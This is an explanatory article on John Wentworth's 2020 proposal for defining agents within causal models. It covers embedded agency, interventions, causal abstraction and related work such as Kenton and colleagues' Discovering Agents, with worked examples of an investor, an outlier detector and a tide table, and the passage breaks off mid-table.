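# John Wentworth's "reductive agency": defining agents within causal models

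## Why look for agents inside a causal model?

Reductive agency is the problem of explaining how agents arise from parts that aren't agents. An agent here is a system that chooses its actions by consulting a model of what those actions would cause. People and other animals are the standard examples, yet they are made of molecules, which don't consult models. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), framed the problem in terms of cause and effect in *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 January 2020.

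In this short post, Wentworth suggests that an agent might appear in a simplified description of a system even when the detailed description contains none. He sketches one partial example and ends by wishing for a general theory. The post is the eleventh of 25 in his sequence *Abstraction 2020*, whose stated aim is "a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency". Most of the background needed to follow the question is in earlier work, starting with the terms "abstraction" and "embedded agency".

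### Agents inside their environment

The usual mathematics of rational choice places the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei only has to find the inputs that score best. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The best-known idealised agent of this kind is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of those environments. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic".

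Emmy, by contrast, lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no clean input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and modify herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Embedded agency is the study of agents like Emmy.

For her, even "choose the best action" is unclear, because her choice is one more fact about the environment. Suppose she can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and calculating its expected value by ordinary conditioning gives 0/0. An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that, given enough time to search, proves that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and so takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent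 does not take the $10, and in standard logic anything follows from a false premise.

### Causal models and interventions

Wentworth uses causal models to get around this problem. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on its direct causes, and people draw it as a graph of arrows without loops. The LessWrong post *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal* gives an example with four variables: whether it rained, whether the sprinkler was on, whether the sidewalk was wet and whether it was slippery. Arrows go from rain and the sprinkler to "wet", and from "wet" to "slippery".

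The arrows show what follows from changing a variable rather than just observing it. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler runs on half of the dry days and never in the rain, and nothing else normally wets the sidewalk. The sidewalk is then wet on 65% of days, and someone who sees it wet should put the chance of rain at 0.30/0.65, or 46%. Someone who empties a bucket of water over it learns nothing about the weather, so their estimate should stay at 30%. Emptying the bucket is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(wet). An intervention fixes a variable from outside, removes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the model as it was, so the sidewalk still becomes slippery. Questions about probabilities and questions about interventions are both queries to the model.

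Interventions also make sense for events that never happen. The sprinkler never runs in the rain, but we can still use the model to work out what would happen if someone switched it on in the rain. Similarly, Emmy can fix the action "take the $5", ignore whatever normally determines her choice, and calculate how much money she would get without dividing by zero.

Wentworth applies this machinery to computer programs as well. For example, a program f can compute factorials by returning 1 when n is 0 and n × f(n−1) otherwise. In what he calls a causal diagram with symmetry, every intermediate result is a variable, and each call to f is a copy of the same small circuit. The full diagram is infinite, but a finite description is enough because the copies are identical. Normally f(5) is 120, but if someone intervened in the machine and set f(3) to 11, f(5) would be 5 × 4 × 11 = 220. The question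 "what if 3 factorial were 11?" therefore has a definite answer when it is about a physical computation, even though it makes no sense in pure arithmetic. Wentworth thought the physical universe also looked like one giant diagram of this kind.

### Throwing information away

No creature could store a diagram of the universe it lives in, so it needs a smaller description. Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean discarding information about a system while keeping the answers to a chosen class of queries. In *What is Abstraction?*, the December 2019 post that opens the sequence, he works from a low-level model and a class of queries to a high-level model that answers them.

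For a gas, the low-level model covers every molecule and the forces between them. The queries are about the whole container, for instance whether the gas is at 12 torr and 110 kelvin with a volume of one cubic metre. By the ideal gas law, a gas in that state contains about 10²⁴ molecules. For an ideal gas, the high-level model replaces all their positions and velocities with three numbers: the temperature, the number of particles and the volume. Similarly, a street map of New York omits potholes, water mains and the width of the streets, but you can still use it to check whether the Metropolitan Museum is less than a mile from the Hudson.

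Wentworth himself noticed a problem with this. If the class of queries is whatever the map happens to have information about, then anything is a map of anything. To fix this, he proposed that some large classes of queries naturally need the same small body of information, an idea that grew into his main later project. In the meantime, he wanted high-level models that were themselves causal, so that an intervention on the simple model would match some intervention on the detailed one.

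### From maps to agents

Wentworth connected abstraction with agents before the sequence. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he argues that most problems of embedded agency reduce to problems of abstraction. He wrote that he was explaining an intuition, and he did not offer a proof.

Wentworth starts by noting that an agent's map (his word for the high-level model) is inside the territory (the world it describes) and smaller than it. Unless the territory has some symmetry that allows perfect compression, the map has to leave things out. An agent that wants reliable predictions from such a map needs an abstraction. A theory of embedded agents therefore has to explain which queries a given map can answer, how to translate a question about the territory into a question about the map (from streets to lines on paper, for example), and what kind of process produces a reliable map.

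Planning requires more of the map. An agent deciding whether to drop an apple has to work out what would happen if it did, even if it ends up holding on to the apple. That is a query about an intervention, so the map must be a causal model. For the plan to work, the intervention on the map must also correspond to one in the territory, so the territory needs a causal description too. The agent must also find itself on the map, which means knowing which variables represent its own computations and actions. Wentworth deferred the question of how an agent should treat copies of itself elsewhere in the world, leaving it for decision theory to address once a theory of abstraction existed.

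A map inside the territory can also change the territory. If enough drivers follow Google's recommended low-traffic route, the route fills up, and someone in the transport department could close roads just to make the forecast wrong. Wentworth proposed that the map-makers would do best to randomise among several routes, as players do in some equilibria in game theory. He expected a theory of ordinary maps, which do not refer to themselves, to explain what counts as winning for a map. That expectation is one of his main reasons for studying abstraction before self-reference.

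The last step in the argument concerns alignment. Someone who wants an AI system to help people must be able to pick out a human being in the territory and have the system, in Wentworth's words, "Figure out their values, and help satisfy those values." This requires a procedure for recognising agents, and therefore map-makers, in a low-level description of the world. The procedure can't treat an agent as a sealed box, because some of the agent's parts may have goals of their own.

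Some of these steps are firmer than others. The claim that a small map must omit things follows almost from counting alone. The step from planning to a causal territory is weaker, because it shows that matching causal models would be enough but leaves open whether something else would also work. Letting Emmy use do() is also awkward, because an intervention comes from outside the model and she is inside the world she models. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) treat the general form of this worry as unresolved. They note that causal models identify actions with interventions, and that a careful decision maker may wonder what justifies this.

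One reader of Wentworth's work on causal diagrams doubted that causation exists in the world itself. If a 1,000-ohm resistor is connected to a one-volt supply, an engineer will say that the voltage causes a current of one milliamp. If it is connected to a one-milliamp current source instead, the engineer will say that the current causes a voltage of one volt, though the resistor and the readings are the same. Wentworth replied that the circuits differ in what would happen if somebody swapped the resistor. A 2,000-ohm resistor would halve the current in the first circuit, where the voltage stays fixed, and double the voltage in the second, where the current stays fixed. Anyone can test this, so the difference is in the world, as long as the power supply counts as part of the system. He granted that the choice of which interventions to care about lies mainly with the modeler.

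### Bacteria that decide

Wentworth's interest in recognising agents began partly in biology. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, he told his interviewer, Daniel Filan, that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as collecting information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But the models they write down are simple dynamical systems, with an occasional feedback loop.

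The cell's search for food shows the mismatch. If you drop a sugar cube into a tray of *E. coli*, the bacteria soon converge on it. At that scale a cell's measurements of the sugar gradient are extremely noisy, so it tracks the concentration over time. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A sensor molecule on its surface responds to sugar, and an adaptation mechanism returns the sensor to baseline if the concentration stays high, so the sensor registers changes in concentration. The equations describe all of this as chemistry. They have no variable for "wants sugar", and Wentworth knew of no method for extracting one from the variables they do have.

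He sees the same gap in neural networks, which are too big for anyone to understand by looking at the numbers, and in financial markets. An efficient market can look very much like an agent without fitting the accepted mathematics of agents. Traders cannot reliably pump money out of it, and standard theorems seemed to imply that any such system acts like a single agent with a utility function. But prices depend on which traders have grown rich along the way, so a market that ends up with 150 shares each of Apple and Google might trade them one for one or two for one, depending on how it got there.

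### Objections to starting with abstraction

The sharpest criticism of the programme came from a commenter on an earlier post, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, who doubted that self-reference could be left for later. Without self-reference, one can treat statements as true or false and beliefs as probabilities. That may stop working once a prediction can alter what it predicts. For example, if a traffic forecaster randomizes its predictions so that announcing them doesn't make them false, that randomness may differ from ordinary uncertainty. Self-reference might then change what a belief is, and perhaps what an abstraction is. Anyone building a theory without it would have too many tempting simplifications to choose from.

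Wentworth agreed that this pointed at the right problem, but he was more confident that the answer would look like probability. His evidence was a puzzle in which an agent rolls two dice, looks at them, and then has to forget everything about their sum while remembering as much else as possible. For a roll of (3, 5), one solution from the comments is to draw a random pair for every other possible sum and store the whole list, with (3, 5) as the pair for 8. Wentworth added that each pair needs to be weighted by the prior probability of its sum, which is 5/36 for 8. The stored beliefs then add no information about the sum, but they still record that if it was 8, the dice showed 3 and 5. The agent randomises its own beliefs without any self-reference, which is suggestive but does not show that the forecaster's randomness is of the same kind.

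Abram Demski, co-author of the Emmy paper, objected to Wentworth's picture of an agent as a finite circuit that takes in data, calculates and makes one decision. Demski argued that a reasoner with limited computing power can't expect to get any single decision right, only to improve over time, so a theory of embedded agents should be about learning. Wentworth replied that people knew cats have goals, and had worked out some of them, long before anyone had heard of evolution, so one can study the finished agent before the process that made it. Demski answered that cats don't get everything right on the first try either, but he saw nothing wrong with studying abstraction in the static setting if Wentworth was making progress there. The reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter liked the attempt to reduce confusion, but thought it hard to predict the most promising direction in such a complicated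 field, and cited this exchange as an example.

Another difficulty is that Wentworth's definition assumes unlimited computing power. A commenter pointed out that in the theory of games with hidden information, finding a near-optimal abstraction typically takes at least as much computation as solving the whole game. An embedded agent could not do that much computation. Wentworth said he would look into it.

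A reader of the work on causal diagrams questioned whether anyone needs to open the black box. The reader thought the way to handle embedded agency was to let agents use incomplete models, which describe only some aspects of the world, and to deal correctly with traps, which are mistakes an agent cannot recover from. Wentworth's reply in that thread did not address this point. His alignment argument does contain an answer of sorts, which is that an agent might act well with incomplete models and still be unable to tell which parts of the world are people.

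Wentworth did respond to the same reader's remark that quantum physics does not fit a classical causal graph. Experiments on entangled particles violate Bell's inequality, a limit on the correlations that ordinary local causes can produce. Wentworth answered that the model can represent the whole wavefunction, the complete quantum state, and track how it evolves. The reader objected that this reduces the graph to a single chain of states, with no parts and no observations. Wentworth thought that the wavefunction does have parts, though they don't correspond to familiar objects, and that the theory of abstraction would have to explain how the two are related.

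The reader was right on the narrow point. A researcher quoted in the mathematics magazine Plus describes the microscopic world as the one domain where Pearl's framework fails. Muthukrishnan (2025), in *Many Worlds as Anti-Conspiracy Theory*, explains that classical causal graphs need a kind of fine-tuning to recover quantum correlations, even if they allow influences at a distance. Muthukrishnan avoids this with the many-worlds interpretation, which Wentworth's reply also relies on, but that solution works outside the classical framework. The problem hardly matters for a bacterium or a neural network, since the reader accepted that useful approximate descriptions take the form of a causal graph. It matters more for Wentworth's stronger claim that every computation in the universe ultimately reduces to one. Three years later, somebody asked in the thread whether Wentworth and the reader had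 settled the question, but they had not discussed it since.

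## What makes a causal model contain an agent?

Wentworth's answer starts from a formula by Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on the Emmy essay. In the 2018 LessWrong post *(A → B) → A*, Garrabrant calls the formula in the title "the type of agency". A is an action and B is a result. The inner arrow, A → B, represents how the action leads to the result, and the outer arrow means that this relationship determines which action happens. For example, someone carries an umbrella because it keeps them dry, and would leave it at home if umbrellas let the rain through.

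A programmer would read the same formula as a function that takes in another function and returns one of that function's possible inputs. The simplest example is argmax, which takes a score for every option and returns the option with the highest score. Given three savings accounts that pay 2%, 5% and 3%, argmax returns the second account. Garrabrant suggested gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, as a looser example, because it converts information about how small changes would affect a score into a small change.

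Garrabrant also noted that the outer arrow has to lose information. With two actions and two possible results, there are four ways the actions can lead to results, so any agent must choose the same action in more than one of them.

The formula alone is too permissive. As one commenter pointed out, a function that ignores its input and always returns the same action also has the right type. To exclude such functions, we need a way to check that the action depends on A → B.

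### The model as an input

In an ordinary causal graph, arrows run from one variable to another. The relationship between two variables is not itself a variable, so nothing in the graph can depend on it. In *Logical Representation of Causal Models* (2020), published two days before the main post, Wentworth deals with this by representing the model as an object, M, which contains the graph and, for each variable, the rule for how it depends on its direct causes.

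An intervention is then a function that takes one model and returns another: M′ = do(Z=1, M). In the sidewalk example, to estimate the chance of rain, someone who sees a wet sidewalk should use M, while someone who emptied a bucket over it should use M′ = do(wet, M).

Once M is an object, a variable's rule can take it as an input. Wentworth writes an agent's action as A = f(M, U), where U is random noise. The result B depends on A in the ordinary way. The usual notation for probabilities doesn't show A's dependence on M, because every probability in a model depends on M. A therefore looks like a root variable, meaning one without direct causes.

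Wentworth draws M as a cloud around the variables it describes, with an arrow from the cloud to A. A is inside the cloud, so the arrow points back into the cloud. He calls this a strange loop, a term from Douglas Hofstadter. A depends on the model of B and not on B itself, so the arrows don't form a true loop. Similarly, someone who buys a bond reads the terms first, and the payment that arrives years later doesn't influence the purchase.

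If the cloud covers A as well as B, then M includes a description of f, which takes M as its input. Such an M can be written down, since a program can contain a copy of its own source code, but an f that predicted A by simulating itself in full would never finish running. The investment example below avoids this problem because the investor only needs the part of M that describes B.

### The investor

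In Wentworth's example, an investor can stake any amount A from $0 to $1, and the payout B depends on the stake. He gives no figures, so suppose that B = 1.5A and that the investor wants to maximize profit, B − A. The profit is 0.5A, so the investor stakes the full $1 and gets back $1.50. A model with no agent could instead treat A as a root variable that always equals 1. Both models predict a stake of $1 and a payout of $1.50 every time, so nobody could tell them apart by observation alone.

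Suppose someone fixes the payout at $1 regardless of the stake, which gives the model do(B=1, M). The profit is now 1 − A, so the investor does best by staking nothing, and the agent model predicts A = 0. In the other model, A doesn't depend on M, so it still predicts A = 1.

The result is the same if someone fixes the payout at $1.50, the amount the investor was already getting. B keeps its old value, but the stake falls to zero because the payout no longer depends on it.

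The two models therefore differ only under intervention. You can't tell from a record of what a system did whether it contains an agent in this sense, unless the record includes changes in how its actions work. This is also why Wentworth needed high-level models that support queries about interventions as well as probabilities.

The investor has to know about the change, though. If someone secretly altered the payout after the investor had paid, both models would predict a stake of $1. In Wentworth's notation, the investor always knows about the change, because the intervention changes the same M that the investor reads.

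### Does an agent need a utility function?

A reader pointed Wentworth to similar work, Gal and Pfeffer's *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2008). Their networks consist of blocks, which are causal models with decisions and utilities (numbers for how much an agent values each outcome). Variables called Mod nodes have whole blocks as their values, so an agent can be uncertain about which model another agent is using.

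In Gal and Pfeffer's main example, Alice and Bob manage opposing baseball teams. Alice decides whether her runner should try to steal a base, and Bob decides whether to call a pitch that makes stealing harder. Experts have publicly advised Alice to steal and Bob to call the pitch. Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that Alice will follow the advice and a 30% chance that she will work out her best response to him. Alice has matching beliefs about Bob, so each manager's model refers to the other's. Gal and Pfeffer prove that a network of models like this can still be converted into an ordinary diagram with no cycle of arrows, as long as the network has no cycle in which a single agent models itself at every step.

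Wentworth thought the main difference was that Gal and Pfeffer use explicit utilities and maximisation. In his version, a variable can do anything with the cloud it reads, including maximise a utility. He wondered whether every such variable could be recast as a maximiser of some utility, perhaps a very artificial one. That would let him reuse their results. Otherwise, there would be a clear difference between goal-directed and arbitrary behaviour. The reader mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an agent is something we ascribe beliefs and goals to, which would suggest that agents basically always have a utility function.

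A small example shows that the answer is no, at least for utilities that depend only on the action and its result. Imagine a device with two buttons, left and right, each of which pays either $1 or $2. The device reads the payouts in advance, then presses left if they differ and right if they are equal. If it were maximising a utility, it would have to prefer:

- left for $1 to right for $2, because it presses left when the payouts differ;
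- right for $2 to left for $2, because it presses right when both pay $2;
- left for $2 to right for $1, because the payouts differ again;
- right for $1 to left for $1, because both pay $1.

These preferences form a cycle, so only a utility that gives all four outcomes the same score fits them. We could also let the utility depend on M and award a point for whatever the device does, but that would only restate the device's behaviour.

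### When the agent is wrong

Another reader asked why Wentworth didn't distinguish the actual model from what the agent believes the model to be. He replied that he could easily draw them separately, but that the interesting cases are those where the two match, as in idealised game theory, where every player knows the rules and the other players' strategies. He later gave an answer he considered better. Clouds exist only in the high-level model, so whatever is inside the cloud is the agent's belief, and the low-level model is the actual one. If the two don't match, the abstraction has failed.

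This is a serious limitation, because real agents are often wrong. Suppose the investor believes the payout is 1.5A when it is really 0.5A. They stake $1, expect $1.50 and get 50 cents. The investor is still choosing an action by consulting a model, and anyone who knows their belief can predict the stake. A commenter on Garrabrant's post had already distinguished the outcome an agent aims at from the outcome it gets. A single M can't represent both, so a general account would need Wentworth's separate drawing, or something like Gal and Pfeffer's blocks.

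### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned a similar idea into an experimental test. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They note that their definition closely matches Garrabrant's.

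They give every variable its own mechanism variable, which sets how that variable depends on its direct causes, instead of using a single object M. In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left.

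The mechanism variables here are the slipperiness of the ice, the distribution of the cheese and the mouse's policy. If an experimenter changes the cheese probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse knows this, it will switch to going left. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. Arrows therefore run from the ice and cheese mechanisms to the policy. These arrows play the same role as Wentworth's cloud, because they make the mouse's choice depend on how the world works. They also show which parts of the model matter to that choice.

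A further test separates the mouse's goal from its means of reaching that goal. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The mouse's response to the cheese mechanism can't be explained in the same way, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model. The algorithm labels the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility.

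The procedure therefore finds utilities without taking them as input, but the proof that it finds the right ones assumes that agents maximise expected utility. The test would classify the two-button device as an agent whose utility is the payout, even though no informative utility explains what the device does.

Like the investor, the mouse has to be able to find out about a change. Kenton and colleagues imagine that it plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. It can adapt to a lasting change in the ice, which is an intervention on a mechanism, but not to a one-off change in the current round. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who uses a sprinkler to keep his grass green and might water less if someone replaced the grass with a type that needs less water. They describe this as "backwards causality", since the consequences drive the behaviour.

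Causes still come before their effects. Kenton and colleagues show this with an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first, so all the arrows point forwards in time. When they merge the two rounds into one diagram, these arrows become an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy.

Under this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same applies to an AI system that stops learning after its training. When a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, one of the paper's authors compared it to the thermostat. Evolution would have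 produced a different reflex in a different environment, so the reflex gets its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. This doesn't fit well with Wentworth's aims, because he wanted to find the agent in the finished bacterium or cat.

Another difference is that Kenton and colleagues define agents by their behaviour, while Wentworth's agent must compute its action from M. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a result by Richens and Everitt that partly connects the two definitions. Under this result, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A system that adapts to only one or two changes might need only a simple switch.

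### Choosing the variables

The test starts from a list of variables that someone has already chosen. The 2022 abstract refers to discovering agents "from empirical data", and *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (2024) adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the reading is either correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeler leaves out the reading instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility.

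*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one instance of a general rule that agency exists only relative to a frame of reference. The paper argues that an agent's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and its ability to adapt all depend on arbitrary choices. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the room to 20°C. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to future work.

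The thermometer example supports a milder conclusion. The three modelers don't contradict each other, and once they have chosen their variables, experiments determine the answer. But they lack a reason to prefer one set of variables to another, and Wentworth hoped to get one from a theory of abstraction.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise a related measure by MacDermott and others, which scores how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it optimises a given utility. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so we can't distinguish it from one that wanders at random. This is less of a problem for Kenton and colleagues, because an experimenter can add cheese and see whether the mouse's policy changes.

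Their example with two mice is harder to answer. The mice race for the same cheese, and each must take the other's decision into account, so the model contains a cycle. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Kenton and colleagues allow cycles between mechanisms, but they assume that the model has a unique solution and that the agents play an equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Large groups of agents may not meet these assumptions, and checking would take a lot of computation.

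### Agents made of agents

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), the most direct successor to this work, combines mechanism variables with a formal theory of causal abstraction. It defines a variable as an agent relative to a given utility if the variable's policy is always a best response to the other mechanisms. Every variable is then an agent relative to a constant utility, since all policies are equally good, so the paper also defines a non-trivial agent as an agent whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This rules out the rock, but the two-button device still qualifies, because its behaviour changes and it is an agent relative to a constant utility.

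Jørgensen and colleagues mainly study when a group of agents amounts to a single agent. One example is the actor-critic method in machine learning, where a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic tries to predict accurately and the actor tries to get a high prediction, so neither directly maximises the reward. But suppose two actions bring rewards of 3 and 7. If the rewards swap, the critic's predictions will swap too, and the actor will change its choice. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a coarser model could treat the actor and critic as one agent that maximises reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one.

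They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. The authors changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that ignored the change in preferences:

| Voting method | Error when each country is an agent | Baseline error |
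|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for their effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents therefore works well under the first two methods but fails under the third. The failure is weaker evidence than the successes, because the third method used an assumed form for each country's utility and a neural network trained to fit it, and a different form might have done better.

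Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high-level variable can't be a non-trivial agent. The main condition is that none of the low-level mechanisms behind it respond to any other mechanism. The high-level model must also preserve all the information about the variable's direct causes, and every setting of the high-level mechanisms must correspond to some low-level intervention. Wentworth wanted to get agents from parts that don't use models. If the mechanisms of those parts don't respond to other mechanisms, they can form a non-trivial agent only if at least one of the other conditions fails, for example because the high-level model discards some of what the agent can observe.

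## How could an agent arise from parts that are not agents?

Wentworth admits in the main post that it seems obvious an agent couldn't arise from parts that are not agents. Adding arrows to an ordinary causal model only gives a bigger ordinary causal model. An arrow passes the value of one variable to another, not a whole model as a cloud does.

In an ordinary causal model, fixing a variable at the value it already has changes nothing else. If rain has already made the sidewalk wet, emptying a bucket over it leaves it just as slippery. But if we fix the investor's payout at the $1.50 they already get, their stake falls from $1 to nothing. So no ordinary model containing only the stake and the payout can describe the investor, however we draw the arrows.

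Wentworth's less obvious answer is that an ordinary low-level model might abstract into a high-level model with a cloud. This requires some queries on the low-level model to give the same answers as high-level queries that change the model inside the cloud.

### When one model abstracts another

The formal definition uses two translations. The first, τ, turns each state of the low-level model L into a state of the high-level model H. The second, ω, turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. We can then predict the high-level result of an intervention i in two ways: by running L with i and translating the outcome, or by translating i and running H. H abstracts L if the two always agree:

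τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election with 99 voters, in three groups that respond differently to two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for every vote, while the high-level model has only each group's total and the winner. τ adds up the votes, and ω leaves interventions on the advertisements unchanged. Forcing the third voter to vote yes has no obvious high-level counterpart, so the abstraction doesn't cover it. Wentworth likewise requires only that an abstraction answer some queries. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formalizes this requirement and recovers many existing definitions of abstraction by varying the choice of queries.

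Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the basic definition in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern think it is too loose. Under this definition, two unrelated models abstract each other if each has only one possible outcome and the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds that τ can sometimes swap values that happen to have the same probability, even if the swap makes no causal sense.

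Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples matters more for agents. We can think of it as a switch and a lamp. In one model, the switch controls the lamp, and experimenters may set only the switch. In the other, the switch and lamp are unconnected, and experimenters must always set both, either on or off. If ω translates "turn on the switch" into "turn on the switch and the lamp", the two models give the same results for every permitted intervention, because in the second model the experimenter does to the lamp what the switch does in the first.

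To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention matches a high-level one only if τ maps the states still possible after the low-level intervention to exactly those still possible after the high-level one. If τ leaves the switch and the lamp unchanged, the low-level intervention "turn on the switch" can match only the high-level intervention "turn on the switch". They also require τ to reach every high-level state, and they call the result τ-abstraction. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, sorts the low-level variables into separate groups and calculates each high-level variable from its own group. It must also support every high-level intervention.

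### The outlier detector

Wentworth's only example of a cloud emerging from ordinary parts is an alarm that compares several measurements of the same hidden quantity. He gives no numbers, so suppose the quantity is a temperature, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 degrees. Five thermometers measure it with errors of about 0.1 degrees, and the alarm sounds if any reading is more than 1 degree from the median.

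Normally, the readings are so close together that the alarm practically never sounds. But suppose someone fixes the third thermometer at 40. The other four still follow the real temperature, so the alarm sounds unless that temperature is between about 39 and 41. That range covers 2 degrees out of 100, so the alarm sounds about 98% of the time. If we only observe that the third thermometer reads 40, the real temperature is probably about 40 too, and the alarm stays silent.

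In the high-level description, a cloud surrounds the temperature and the readings, and the alarm sounds if any arrow from the temperature to a reading is missing. This description correctly predicts that the alarm stays silent in normal running and when someone changes the temperature, because the readings follow. It is also nearly always right when someone fixes one thermometer's reading. It fails if someone fixes all five readings at 40, because all the arrows are then missing but the readings agree and the alarm stays silent. It also fails if someone rewires the third thermometer to copy the second.

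How much these failures matter depends on which interventions we expect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) measures approximate abstraction by averaging the error over a chosen distribution of interventions. If 95% of interventions fix one thermometer at 40 and 5% fix all five there, the cloud description is wrong about 7% of the time. Its accuracy also depends on the noise. If the normally distributed errors were about 1 degree instead of 0.1, the alarm would sound roughly four times in five even when nothing was wrong.

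The 2% of misses after someone fixes one thermometer happen when the thermometer would have read about 40 anyway. The alarm responds to the readings, not to the missing arrow, so it still follows the rule that fixing a variable at its existing value changes nothing. More accurate thermometers and a lower threshold would make these misses rarer, but an alarm that relies only on the readings can't avoid them entirely. The investor, by contrast, responds even when the payout keeps its old value.

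Wentworth notes that the example also lacks a strange loop, because the alarm is outside the cloud and doesn't affect the thermometers. The example therefore isn't yet an agent.

### Maps that stand in for the real thing

A loop is harder to get, because in a low-level model a later payout can't change an earlier stake. But Wentworth had also described systems that behave as if they contained a causal arrow that isn't there.

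Suppose a harbour office calculates a tide table from the positions of the moon and the sun. These positions determine both the tide and the table. If the calculation is good enough, the table matches the tide as if someone had measured it, so a simple model can have an arrow from the tide to the table. Wentworth calls this a map-impersonator. If a gate opens whenever the table shows more than 3 metres, the tide also seems to control the gate, which makes the system a controller-impersonator.

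Suppose someone dams the harbour and holds the water at 2 metres while the table shows 4. The simple model predicts that the gate will stay shut, but it opens. Wentworth solves this by changing the translation, so that "set the tide to 2 metres" in the simple model means "set both the tide and the table to 2 metres" in the detailed one. The gate then stays shut in both models.

This is the same move as with the switch and the lamp, and Beckers and Halpern's rule forbids it if τ leaves the tide and the table as they are. But it is less arbitrary here, because the office's calculation normally keeps the table consistent with the tide, whereas nothing connects the switch to the lamp.

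A thermostat can be modeled without this solution. At a detailed level, the room and the heater affect each other, but a model with a single arrow from the dial to the temperature still correctly predicts that turning the dial changes the long-run temperature and that heating the room with a fire doesn't move the dial. Wentworth compares a thermostat to a thermometer in reverse, because it makes the air match its display.

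Wentworth conjectured that whenever the causal structure of a simple model follows from that of a detailed one, the simple model comes from merging variables, from processes that make a map match a territory (or the reverse), or from both. This would help anyone looking for agents, because a high-level arrow that merging variables can't explain would be a sign of a map or a controller. The conjecture is informal, and he didn't prove it. It also needs some limit on ω, because the switch and the lamp can seem connected without any map or controller in the system.

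### An investor made of ordinary parts

We can apply this solution to the investor, although Wentworth didn't. Suppose the investor's memory, K, holds two numbers: the payout for staking nothing and the payout for staking $1. The investor stakes $1 if the second number minus $1 is greater than the first, and otherwise stakes nothing. If the payout rises or falls in a straight line with the stake, one of these two choices is always best. Normally K contains $0 and $1.50, so the investor compares 50 cents with nothing and stakes $1. Every part is a stored number or a simple calculation, and all the arrows point forwards in time.

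In the high-level model, fixing the payout at $1 makes the investor stake nothing. The low-level model can do several things, depending on what we change:

| Change to the low-level model | Stake | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | $1.50 |
| Fix the payout at $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Set both numbers in K to $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Fix the payout at $1 and set both numbers in K to $1 | $0 | $1 |

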